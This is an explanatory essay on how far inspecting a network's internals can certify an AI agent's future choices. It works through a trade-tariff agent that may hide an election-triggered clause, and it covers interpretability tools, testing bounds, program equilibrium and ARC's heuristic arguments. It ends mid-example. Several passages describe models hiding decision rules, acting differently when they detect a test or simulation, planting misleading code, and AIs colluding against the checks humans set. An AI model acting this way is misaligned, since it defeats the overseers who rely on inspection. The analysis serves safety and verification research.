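# How far inspecting a neural network's internals can certify its future choices

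## What it would take to certify a network's choices from its insides

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. It might be used for certification, which means examining an AI agent's network before the agent acts and establishing how it will choose in situations nobody has tested. Certification would most obviously help those who have to rely on a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through, and lists treaties, economic policies and contracts as settings where trust is essential and hard to establish. It also suggests that AI agents might serve as commitment devices. Anyone with a copy of an agent's network can read every number in it, while a human negotiator's intentions are private.

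Suppose two countries sign a trade agreement and one of them, the committer, lets an AI agent set its tariffs. Every month the agent reads customs figures, news reports and diplomatic messages, then either keeps the agreed tariffs or raises them. The committer promises that the agent will keep the agreement unless the other country breaks it first, and hands over the agent's network as proof. The other country, the inspector, wants a certificate, meaning a justified statement about how the agent will behave over a stated set of situations, including ones that have never come up. The inspector fears that the agent's decision rule, the conditions inside the network that determine its choice, has more conditions than the one promised. For example, the agent might also raise tariffs when an election is close and the domestic steel industry is in trouble, but in almost every month it would act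 exactly like one that follows the promised rule.

### What the inspector receives

The file that changes hands contains the network's weights, which are numbers fixed by training. A large model has billions of them. To process a month's documents, the network converts the text into lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the outcome on. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input. The policy is the full mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. An inspector with white-box access, meaning access to weights and activations, can run the network on any invented month's documents and record every activation. Black-box access gives only inputs and outputs.

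In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ encodes the input text, the attention blocks (Attn) carry information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP blocks transform the information at each position. Because the total is a sum, an inspector can ask how much each block contributed to the final choice. The blocks are not independent, though. Each one computes its contribution from the total so far, so removing an early block changes what all the later ones do.

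If a programmer had written the agent by hand, an inspector could look for a line such as "if the partner has broken the agreement, raise tariffs; otherwise keep them". The theory of program equilibrium in effect assumes this when it lets agents read each other's source code. A trained network has no such line. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well and keeps whatever arithmetic achieves that, which can look strange. In one case they cite, a small transformer learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black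 Box*, repeat Chris Olah's comparison of interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which if anything understates the difficulty, since a compiled program did once have source code.

Looking at single neurons, each of which is one entry in a layer's activations, does not help much either. Barez and colleagues describe widespread polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions by letting concepts share neurons. In the tariff agent, one neuron might respond both to a partner's violation and to storms at sea. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one concept.

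### Tools for reading and testing a network

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Certifying a network's future choices requires the ability to predict them. Ridding a chatbot of a bad habit might be possible without that ability, so success there is weak evidence that anyone could certify how the network will behave in a new situation.

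The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that an inspector trains to read a stated property from activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, the inspector fits W and b on labelled examples, and g turns the score Wh + b into a prediction. The inspector can train a probe to distinguish months in which the partner cheated from months in which it complied, using only the agent's activations. High accuracy would mean that the activations contain this information, but the agent might ignore it and set tariffs by the election calendar. Barez and colleagues stress that a network can contain information without using it, and they warn that a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. A standard check, due to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe.

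To learn what the network uses, an inspector has to interfere with it. Ablation switches a component off by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Activation patching swaps in activations from a run on a different input. Either way the inspector measures the change in some score M, such as the agent's preference for keeping the tariffs over raising them:

effect of component S on input x = M(network on x) − M(network on x with the activations of S replaced)

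The inspector could run the agent on a month in which its partner complied, but copy in one component's activations from an otherwise identical month in which the partner cheated. If the agent now raises tariffs, that component carries information about the violation to the decision. Repeating this test across components and connections yields a circuit, the subset of them that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything else is switched off or replaced. Null results are harder to interpret, because if removing a component changes nothing, the component may be idle or a redundant pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

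Probing and patching both start from something the inspector already suspects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder E turns the activations h into a list of coefficients z = E(h), most of them zero, and a decoder D rebuilds the activations from z. Training minimises the average, over a large body of text, of

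‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The λ term penalises using many entries at once by adding up the absolute values of the coefficients, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Counting the nonzero coefficients would be more direct, but a count gives the training procedure no slope to follow. With luck, each entry then corresponds to one concept that a person can name. In the tariff agent, one entry might become active on reports of a violation and another on news of a coming election. If the election entry turned out to influence the tariff choice, the inspector would have found a condition missing from the promise. But Barez and colleagues caution that an SAE may reconstruct the activations well in a different way from the network's own, and that a feature with a sensible label may play no part in what the network does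 next.

Steering means changing activations during a run to change behaviour. The inspector picks a direction v, often the average activations on one kind of input minus the average on another, and replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In a month when the partner complied, the inspector could add a "partner has cheated" direction and watch whether the agent raises tariffs. If it does, the direction causally influences the choice, though other factors may too. According to Barez and colleagues, steering directions often have weaker effects on tasks that are related to, but distinct from, the ones that produced them.

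### Three strengths of claim

The weakest useful claim is that a finding should shift the inspector's odds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the arithmetic for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to expose its faults. To apply it to inspection, suppose a search of the network would flag a hidden election clause 90% of the time if one existed and raise a false alarm 10% of the time if none did. A clean search would then cut the odds of a hidden clause by a factor of nine (0.1/0.9). If the false-alarm rate were 85%, a clean search would cut the odds by only a third (0.1/0.15). A method's hit rate is therefore nearly useless without its false-alarm rate. Measuring the hit rate also requires what Kaur calls a positive control, which here would be a network known to contain such a clause. Kaur leaves interpretability to later work and expects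 it to need its own statistical model, so these figures only illustrate the logic.

A stronger claim bounds the failure rate over a stated distribution, for example that the agent breaks its promise in fewer than one in a thousand months drawn in a given way. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want AI regulation to use claims of this form. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs, and a statistical tool would then compute an upper limit on the true failure rate without inspecting the network's internals. Their tool, RoMA, randomly perturbs an input many times and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal curve to those scores, rescaling them if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that a score crosses a danger threshold. The result depends on how well the curve fits, and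 Levy and Perl acknowledge that it does not fit in every domain. RoMA also models failures as natural accidents, not as exceptions that a trade partner has a motive to hide.

A worst-case guarantee covers every situation in the stated set. When the set is small, every case can be tested. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the problem size up to which the model makes no mistakes. For multiplication, it treats models with 7 and 14 billion parameters as safe up to 20, and one with 72 billion as safe up to 40. These results hold only for a specific wording of the prompt, so for safety-critical uses the paper advises measuring with several prompts and using the lowest value.

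When the set is too large to enumerate, the inspector needs a proof. Levy and Perl cite Katz and colleagues, who verified exact safety properties for an implementation of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with networks of about 300 neurons. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. A tariff agent that reads a month of documents is far beyond that limit. This is one reason researchers are interested in mechanistic estimates, which are predictions they deduce from the weights rather than extrapolate from sampled outputs.

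### What testing alone can establish

The inspector could also test the agent without examining the network's insides. If the agent fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence (Kaur gives the exact threshold as 2,995). By the rule of three, the upper limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, so ruling out rarer failures takes more trials. Levy and Perl note that aviation standards require a failure probability of at most one in a billion per working hour for functions such as flight control. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

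Trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the inspector writes 300 scenarios and makes ten variants of each. If outcomes within a family of variants have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard correction that Kaur describes divides the sample size by 1.9. The 3,000 trials are then equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones, and the upper limit nearly doubles.

A worse problem is that the bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Kaur argues this by supposing that all the failures fall within some region A of the possible situations. A may have almost no probability in testing but nearly all of it in use, in which case any number of clean trials is compatible with near-certain failure in use. For the tariff agent, A might consist of months with a close election and a struggling steel industry. Few months picked at random from the historical record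 would fit that description, but those are the months for which the partner wanted a promise.

This worry is practical as well as logical. Kaur compared two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, however, and real attacks might lie closer to the benchmarks. Small differences can matter too. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20% after minor changes of syntax. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which Barez and colleagues count among the main reasons for inspecting its internals. The agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, its memory and the software around it, so even a perfect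 certificate for the network would cover only part of what decides the tariffs.

### Why a partial explanation does not add up to a guarantee

Inspection could in principle avoid the sampling problem, because one mechanism handles many inputs. Suppose the inspector established that the documents influence the tariff choice only through a single internal value, "the partner has broken the agreement". Two checks, one with the value set to yes and one with it set to no, would then settle what the agent does in every possible month, though whether the agent sets the value correctly is a further question. Patching can find a route from the violation to the tariffs, but to show that it is the only route, the inspector would have to rule out others throughout the rest of the network.

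The rest of the network is usually large. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that components outside it may handle edge cases. Those are the cases the inspector is worried about. A higher percentage would not solve the problem, because it would still be an average. Suppose the agent is scored in each of 1,000 months, and a positive score means that it keeps the agreement. The inspector's explanation predicts +1 every month, and this is correct in 999 of them. In the remaining month, just before the election, the unexplained part of the network contributes −2, so the real score is −1 and the agent raises tariffs. The explanation's squared error is only 0.4% of the total squared score, but it fails to predict the only month in which the agent breaks the agreement.

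Suppose the score on input x is c(x) + r(x), where c is the explained part and r is the remainder. If the inspector can prove that r(x) is smaller in size than c(x) for every x in the stated set, the remainder can never flip the choice on those inputs, even if nobody understands it. A guarantee therefore requires only a partial explanation and a proof that the remainder is small enough.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, ask for a guarantee of this form, in which disturbances confined to the neglected part of the network cannot move a chosen quantity by more than a fixed amount ε. They argue that current tools, which aim at accurate reconstruction or human readability, provide no guarantees about what they miss. Their proposal borrows from renormalisation, which physicists use to work out which fine details a large-scale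 description can safely ignore. It is still a research agenda, and they expect such bounds to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions. The minimal version they consider reasonably achievable is also probabilistic, so even success might give the inspector a bound over a distribution and not a guarantee for every month.

For now, Barez and colleagues recommend that inspectors state how much of the network they examined and limit their claims to that portion. For the tariff agent, that could mean replacing "no election clause" with the much weaker finding "no election clause among the tenth of components and connections with the highest attribution scores".

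## Game theory of agents that can read each other

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to trust one another easily because each will be able to read the other's code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a strong version of this claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people cannot keep AI systems in check by setting them against each other once the systems can coordinate "via reasoning about (probability distributions over) each others' code". In his example, people use one AI to check nanotechnology designs produced by another. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, and a capable enough checker could verify this commitment and rely on it. Yudkowsky thinks humans would be left out of such deals because they "can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences".

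Wei Dai, a leading proponent of the claim, applied it to mergers. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai suggested that two AIs could build a third to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then hand it everything they own. They would only need to inspect the new system during its construction, which Dai thought "much easier" than verifying what code an existing AI runs. The tariff partner needs the harder kind of verification, because it deals with a system that is already running. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai still expected AIs to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans.

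### Program equilibrium

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two countries each choose once between keeping tariffs low (cooperating) and raising them (defecting). If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Whatever the other country does, each country gets one more point by defecting, so both defect and each get 0.

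In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game by having each player submit a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, summarise his solution as a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both countries submit this program, each gets 2. If one country switches to any other program, its opponent defects and it gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing programs against an opponent that always defects, so transparency does not guarantee cooperation.

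Tennenholtz's program only compares its opponent's text with its own, so it will defect against a program that differs only in the name of a variable. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) cites an earlier judgement that this is too fragile for practical use. The method would not work for neural networks, because two countries that trained their agents separately would end up with different weights even if both agents followed the same rule.

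### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program looks for a proof of what its opponent will do. Critch and colleagues study one called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which is a limited-search version of the earlier program FairBot. DUPOC checks every possible proof of up to k characters, cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC.

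It is less obvious what happens when DUPOC meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, and the other is waiting for the same proof. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% of them predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect. In fact, if k is large enough, they cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Write C for "both programs cooperate" and □X for "X has a proof". Leaving aside the limit on proof length, the argument runs as follows:

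1. The programs' code guarantees that □C → C. If a proof of cooperation exists, both programs find it and cooperate.
2. Logic allows the construction of a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and means "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate". In symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C).
3. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and the two together give a proof of C. So □Ψ → □C.
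4. Combining this with step 1 gives □Ψ → C. That is exactly what Ψ states, so these steps have proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ now has a proof, C follows.

CUPOD is a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though it seems more cooperative than DUPOC. CUPOD's choice also depends on k, the maximum length of proof it can find. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if k is 10, because the proof of defection doesn't fit into ten characters, but it finds the proof and defects if k is a billion.

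Specialists make mistakes about these games too. Critch and colleagues include an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They answer that the program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Löb's theorem to show that it defects. Because this opponent never defects, the implication is true only if the program defects. The program therefore defects if it can prove that it will defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

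Duclaux and colleagues also settle the game between DUPOC and CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. They use a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns any proof into another of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must play opposite actions against each other. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. The proof assistant Lean has checked the result, as part of a formalisation of about 159,000 lines written mostly by AI agents. Some other pairings remain undecided because they depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search failed.

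All these programs are a few lines long and completely readable, so if experts can mispredict them, having an agent's code is far from knowing what the agent will do.

DUPOC also cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues point out that it would therefore defect against an opponent made of "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse efficiently, even if that opponent was going to cooperate. A trained network looks like an extreme case of such code. Computing time is another obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the length of the proofs being searched. Critch and colleagues reply that a program could try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, but this helps only if somebody already has the proof.

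The proof can also establish a probability of cooperation instead of certainty. In this version, each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 99%.

### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that programs should run each other instead of proving things about each other. As DiGiovanni and Clifton describe it, his program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's move against it and copies that move. Two copies simulate each other in ever deeper layers until one of them cooperates outright, and then every layer above it cooperates too. On average this takes 1/ε layers, or 100 if ε is 1%. An opponent that always defects can exploit the program only when the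 program cooperates outright. With the payoffs above, that opponent earns 3ε on average, far less than the 2 it could earn by cooperating.

Simulation suits neural networks better than proof does, because anyone with a copy of a network can run it without understanding it. But each run tests only one situation, and the inputs the network will receive in the future are not yet available. The simulated copy must also be unable to detect that it is in a simulation. DiGiovanni and Clifton hide from each program its depth in the nested simulations, because a program with this information could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

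Inspection can also reveal more than the committer wants to show. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first knows how strong its own army is, but the second doesn't. The first also has a weak point in one of two places. If its army is strong, it could avoid a war by proving this and getting a better offer. But inspectors who assessed the army would also learn where the weak point is, and the second country could then attack there. So a strong first country keeps inspectors out, and if the second thought a strong army unlikely enough, they go to war. A country that hands over its tariff agent might have a similar worry, since the agent's weights could reveal how far the country would give way in the next negotiation.

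DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which each side commits to reveal its private information only to a counterpart whose commitments meet the agreed terms. They prove that such commitments can sustain any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. They also build a version based on simulation, in which a player may gain by cheating, but by at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

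### What partial transparency achieves

An inspector of a real network will see only part of how it works. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a signal about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The signal is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be.

Their most useful result for certification is about what they call undetectable deviations. Suppose that, whatever agent a country submits, it could have submitted another that looks the same to its partner but takes any action the country likes. The partner's response then cannot depend on what the agent will do. If both countries are in this position, they face the original game again, and the only equilibrium in which neither randomises is mutual defection. Black-box testing can leave them in this position if agents can tell tests from real use. So in this model, inspecting the tariff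 agent helps only if the inspector's report would have differed for an agent with a hidden election clause.

Duclaux and colleagues then measure how much transparency cooperation needs. They take eight programs and set a level of caution, the minimum probability of facing a suitable opponent at which a program will cooperate. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. They test signals based on how similarly programs behave and signals based on how similar their code is. For behavioural signals at a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 47%. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population that evolves towards programs with higher payoffs ends up in it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold is 14% for behavioural signals and 7% for code-based ones, whereas programs that require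 certainty before cooperating need full transparency.

These percentages should not be applied to neural networks, because the opponent in the model is one of eight known programs and the signal helps to identify it, whereas the inspector of a trained network has no list of candidates. The single sharp threshold depends on how the undecided pairings turn out, although full cooperation at high transparency does not. Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude.

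### Experiments with language models

Until recently, programs were poor at understanding each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament from 2013 in which arbitrary programs received their opponents' source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Language models do much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance. Newer models may well score higher, but this is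 an easy version of the inspector's task, with short Python programs and one known opponent.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff honestly, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to maximise it. Only the deceptive agents made much use of feints (code that seemed designed mainly to mislead), but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers then simulated evolution, with types that earned higher payoffs becoming more common, and found that readable code evidently does not guarantee an honest population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the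 plain payoff-maximisers took over.

In Glass, each player's strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the main tournament) reads both documents and decides whether the first player shares a sum of money or takes all of it. Among nine strategies, the one that shares with exactly those who would share with it won. A strategy that always takes came last, because every other strategy except the unconditionally generous one refused to share with it. The payoffs favour this result, since receiving a share is worth about five times what giving one costs.

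In both sets of experiments, the text a player submits for others to read also determines that player's move. A player cannot submit one strategy and play another, so the experiments show how agents behave once the commitment problem is solved.

### Opaque networks, false copies and threats

The theory assumes that a sufficiently capable agent can work out what another agent will do from its internals. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that this will hold for systems produced by training rather than deliberate design. Such systems may be as messy as brains, and greater intelligence may not be enough to predict them. No human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. Researchers have spent years trying to emulate the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and they still mostly don't understand how it works. AI systems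 might even be worse than humans at reading each other, since humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life.

The comparison with animals probably overstates the problem. A map of a worm's neurons leaves out much of what determines how they act, while the inspector of an artificial network has every weight and can run the network as often as it likes. But this access only shows the inspector how the network behaves in individual cases, and Leskelä's broader point still holds. An agent that can explain another's past decisions may be unable to verify what the other will do in a particular negotiation.

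Leskelä considers several ways around this. The agents could jointly pay for a far more powerful arbitrator that only verifies commitments, although it might cost more than the deals are worth. They could also rebuild themselves, perhaps in modular form, so that others can read them. The first advanced systems would then be bad at making commitments, though their successors might be good at it.

Even a perfect reading of a network is useless if a different network makes the decision. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a player has to show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. The committer in the tariff case could hand over an honest agent and install another, retrain the agent after the inspection, or add a few lines of ordinary software that override it before elections. The machine that sets the tariffs could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it is running,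 for comparison with the inspected file, but the inspector would have to trust the machine. A matching fingerprint for the weights also would not verify the software around them. Leskelä adds that an agent could secretly change something in its environment before it makes itself transparent.

Dai's merger proposal is in effect an answer to this. If both countries build and install the agent together, on a machine they both guard, neither has to trust the other's claim about what is running, but they still have to establish what the agent will do.

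An unreadable network could instead submit a much simpler program to negotiate for it, so that the partner needs to understand only the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games work roughly this way, with a language model writing a short program that makes the moves. A tariff program could be a single rule, such as "keep the agreed rate unless the partner's published rate exceeds it". But somebody has to decide whether a vague subsidy or a delay at the border counts as a violation, and if a network decides, the partner has to inspect that network too. The country must also be bound to accept the program's decisions. Leskelä makes the same point more generally, arguing that delegation helps only if the act of delegating is already credible.

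An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can prove in the same way that it will carry out a threat. The tariff agent, for example, could prove that it will impose an embargo unless its partner gives up some territory. Leskelä thinks promises would still benefit more than threats, because verifying a complicated agent takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat can refuse to look. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since anyone can see how they work. They are well suited to destructive threats but mostly too crude for a trade agreement. If inspection became easy and routine, targets would find it harder to refuse and would be less protected from threats.

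### How reliable an inspection has to be

None of this means that an inspection has to be perfect. Suppose that trading with an agent that keeps its promise pays 3, staying out pays 1, and a betrayal costs 100. If p is the chance of betrayal after a clean inspection, trade is worthwhile when

3(1 − p) − 100p > 1, or p < 2/103 ≈ 1.9%

Now suppose that 10% of the agents on offer are disguised betrayers and that honest agents always pass. Without an inspection, trading has an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 100 = −7.3, so it is better to stay out. If the inspector misses a fraction m of the betrayers, the chance that an agent which passes is a betrayer is

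p = 0.1m / (0.9 + 0.1m)

This is below 2/103 as long as m is below 18/101, or 17.8%, so the inspector has to catch about 82% of the betrayers. If the loss from a betrayal is 10,000, p has to be below 2/10,003, and the inspector has to catch about 99.8% of the betrayers.

False alarms raise the required catch rate. If the inspector also rejects a fifth of the honest agents, honest agents make up a smaller share of those that pass, so the required rate in the first case rises from 82% to about 86%. The country also loses a fifth of its good trades.

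In terms of Duclaux and colleagues' model, a country needs a caution of about 0.98 in the first case and about 0.9998 in the second. Both are above 0.9, the highest level they tested short of certainty. At certainty, cooperation required full transparency.

Showing that an inspector meets the higher standard is also much harder. If an inspector catches all 17 planted betrayers in a test, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 18%, with 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 0.18% would require nearly 1,700 catches in a row. The planted betrayers would also have to be as well hidden as those a real opponent would build.

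## Proofs and deductive estimates of what a network will do

An inspector who could deduce a network's behaviour from its weights would not have to rely on tests that the network passed or on experiments with networks deliberately trained to misbehave. If there are too many inputs to test one by one, the deduction requires a proof, and understanding how the network works might make that proof short enough to carry out.

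### Shorter proofs from understanding

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers on Max-of-K, the task of reading K whole numbers and outputting the largest. Each network has one attention head, which attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually gets the highest score.

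Suppose each sequence contains K = 4 numbers, each from 0 to 63. Brute force means checking all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. Someone who knows the network's mechanism can instead group the sequences by the few numbers that matter most, such as the largest and its strongest competitor, and check only the worst case in each group. A proof that tracks three such numbers takes on the order of 64³ steps, about 262,000.

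Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Each strategy produces a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Shorter proofs drew on more understanding of the network's mechanism. More faithful accounts of that mechanism gave tighter bounds, but shortening a proof generally loosened its bound. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that supported the work, describes the two extremes of proof length in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but is enormously long, while a one-line proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

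Bounds loosen because a proof must allow for every way the unexplained parts of a network might interact. Suppose an explanation puts the tariff agent's score for keeping the agreement at +1, but leaves out 1,000 contributions of size 0.01 and unknown sign. In the worst case they are all negative and add up to −10, so the proof fails. If the signs are independent coin flips, the sum typically has a size of around 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, and it would have to fall more than three standard deviations below zero to flip the choice. The inspector may see no reason for the signs to be mostly negative, but proving that they aren't is much harder. For this reason ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal.

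### Presuming independence

ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, in which one assumes that quantities are unrelated, makes a best guess, and revises it when someone points out structure that relates them. For example, to estimate how often 0 appears among the decimal digits of π, one treats the digits as random and guesses one in ten. In an image network, a neuron that detects curves may feed another curve detector in a later layer. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, whereas in a heuristic argument one assumes there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

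For the Max-of-K network, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But unlike a proven lower bound, an estimate can exceed the true accuracy. The unexplained parts of a network with nothing hidden in it may well behave like independent coin flips, but a committer who wanted to hide an election clause would arrange for those parts to act together in a few particular months.

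The approach depends on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that a surprising regularity in a computation always has a reason. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director argues that mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained such regularities eventually. For example, if simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table, somebody will work out why. Machine learning is so far an exception, because researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves maths problems drawn from a simple distribution but cannot derive that rate by analysing how the model works.

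### Measuring what is left unexplained

ARC uses a method called surprise accounting to tell a complete explanation from a partial one. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the things that had to be true of the network for the explanation to work. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes-or-no inputs and outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, the outputs are like 256 coin flips that all came up TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit to the first term, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR of two random inputs is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits,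 for a total of 107.

The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, and "X or not X" is always TRUE. Checking this takes 23 bits (one for the last gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and seven for the pattern of ANDs and ORs) and leaves no remaining surprise.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. For example, if training in effect picked the best of 2⁴⁰ random networks, it applied 40 bits of optimisation, and one would expect that much selection to produce 40 bits of surprise.

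### A network with ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One of them reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and must output the position of the smaller. It has two hidden neurons and ten parameters, and it gets about one answer in 13,000 wrong.

ARC also built a version by hand that never makes a mistake. Write ReLU(z) for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

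1. After reading x₀, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀).
2. After reading x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
3. The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 comes to 2(x₀ − x₁), which is positive exactly when x₁ is the smaller number.

The trained network has the same design with less tidy numbers. ARC first rescales it, which doesn't change its behaviour, so that the weights on the inputs are +1 and −1. If u = ReLU(x₀) and v = ReLU(−x₀), the neurons' final values are

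first neuron = ReLU(x₁ − a·u + b·v)
second neuron = ReLU(c·u − d·v − x₁)

where a and d are at most 1, and b and c are at least 1. In the hand-built version all four equal 1. The score difference is Δ = Q × (second neuron) − P × (first neuron), with P and Q positive. When x₀ is positive, v is zero and there are three cases:

- If x₁ is below a·x₀, only the second neuron is active and Δ = Q(c·x₀ − x₁). This is positive, which is correct because x₁ is smaller.
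- If x₁ is above c·x₀, only the first neuron is active and Δ = −P(x₁ − a·x₀). This is negative, which is correct because x₀ is smaller.
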